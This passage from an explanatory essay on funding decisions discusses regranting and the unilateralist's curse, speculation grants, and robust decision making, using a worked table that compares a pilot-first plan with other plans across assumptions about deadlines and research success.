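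The same arithmetic makes harmful projects more likely to be funded. If each regrantor has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a project that would do serious damage, at least one of the ten will approve it 40% of the time. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A funder can reduce the danger by letting any regrantor object to a grant as harmful, while leaving the person with the budget to settle disagreements about how much good it would do.

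Regranting favours small projects even more than the S-process does. If ten people split $10 million equally, each has $1 million and can support something larger only by persuading others to contribute, which means deciding as a committee again. The best use of regranting may be to find projects that a larger funder can expand later.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes quicker "speculation grants" outside its main rounds, according to Longterm Wiki. The grant directory Granted AI reports that in 2026 applicants needed one of these grants to be eligible for the full process. This saves the recommenders' time, but a project that no early judge likes never reaches them. As with the S-process, there seems to be no good evidence on whether regranting picks better projects than a committee would. To find out, someone would have to count the failures as well as the famous successes, and learn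 what the committee would have funded.

### Plans that work under many models

When experts disagree about when a volcano will erupt, Ord says in the 80,000 Hours interview, a nearby town needs both an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes within a year and earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes in ten. The town shouldn't just pick the date that suits it. *Robust decision making*, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, applies this kind of thinking systematically. Analysts test each plan under many combinations of assumptions, often thousands, without having to agree on how likely each combination is. They look for a plan that does acceptably in nearly all of them, find the conditions in which it does badly, change the plan and test it again.

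A small version for the $100 million budget uses nine combinations. The flagship takes four years. The third plan starts with a one-year, $5 million pilot that always gives the right answer, and holds back $80 million until the result is known.

| Yearly deadline rate | Chance the flagship would work | Cheap measures only | Flagship at once | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.52 | 1.14 | 1.69 |
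| 10% | 20% | 1.52 | 2.15 | 2.49 |
| 10% | 40% | 1.52 | 3.49 | 3.56 |
| 30% | 5% | 1.52 | 0.96 | 1.37 |
| 30% | 20% | 1.52 | 1.41 | 1.62 |
| 30% | 40% | 1.52 | 2.01 | 1.94 |
| 50% | 5% | 1.52 | 0.87 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 20% | 1.52 | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 40% | 1.52 | 1.35 | 1.31 |

Under one rule, a plan is acceptable if it comes within 0.4 points of the best of the three. Cheap measures pass in six of the nine combinations, starting the flagship immediately passes in five, and the pilot passes in all nine, although it is the best plan in only four. Colleagues who disagree about both the deadline and the research could therefore all accept the pilot.

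The pilot's largest shortfall against cheap measures is 0.32 points, when the yearly rate is 50% and the flagship has a 5% chance of working. This is mainly because the deadline often arrives before the $80 million is spent. An analyst would look for ways to reduce that shortfall. If the team could finish the pilot in six months, the largest shortfall would drop to 0.18 points.

Choosing the models and the standard still takes judgement. Passing in six of the nine combinations doesn't mean a two-thirds chance of success, since the nine may not be equally likely. Adding another row for slow deadlines would make cheap measures look worse. If the standard were 0.3 points, the pilot would fail in one combination. The table also leaves out pilots that give misleading results.

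Robust decision making tends to favour plans that start small and can change course. It can still lead to a large programme, but usually in stages. Planners have used it for problems such as water supply, where it may take decades to learn whether a plan worked and nobody can see how the rejected plan would have done. There is therefore little evidence that the method produces better results, but colleagues can use it to find out which of their disagreements affect the decision. In the table, if the yearly deadline rate is 10%, the pilot is the best plan whether the flagship's chance of working is 5% or 40%. Staff who agree on that rate can therefore start without settling their disagreement about the research.
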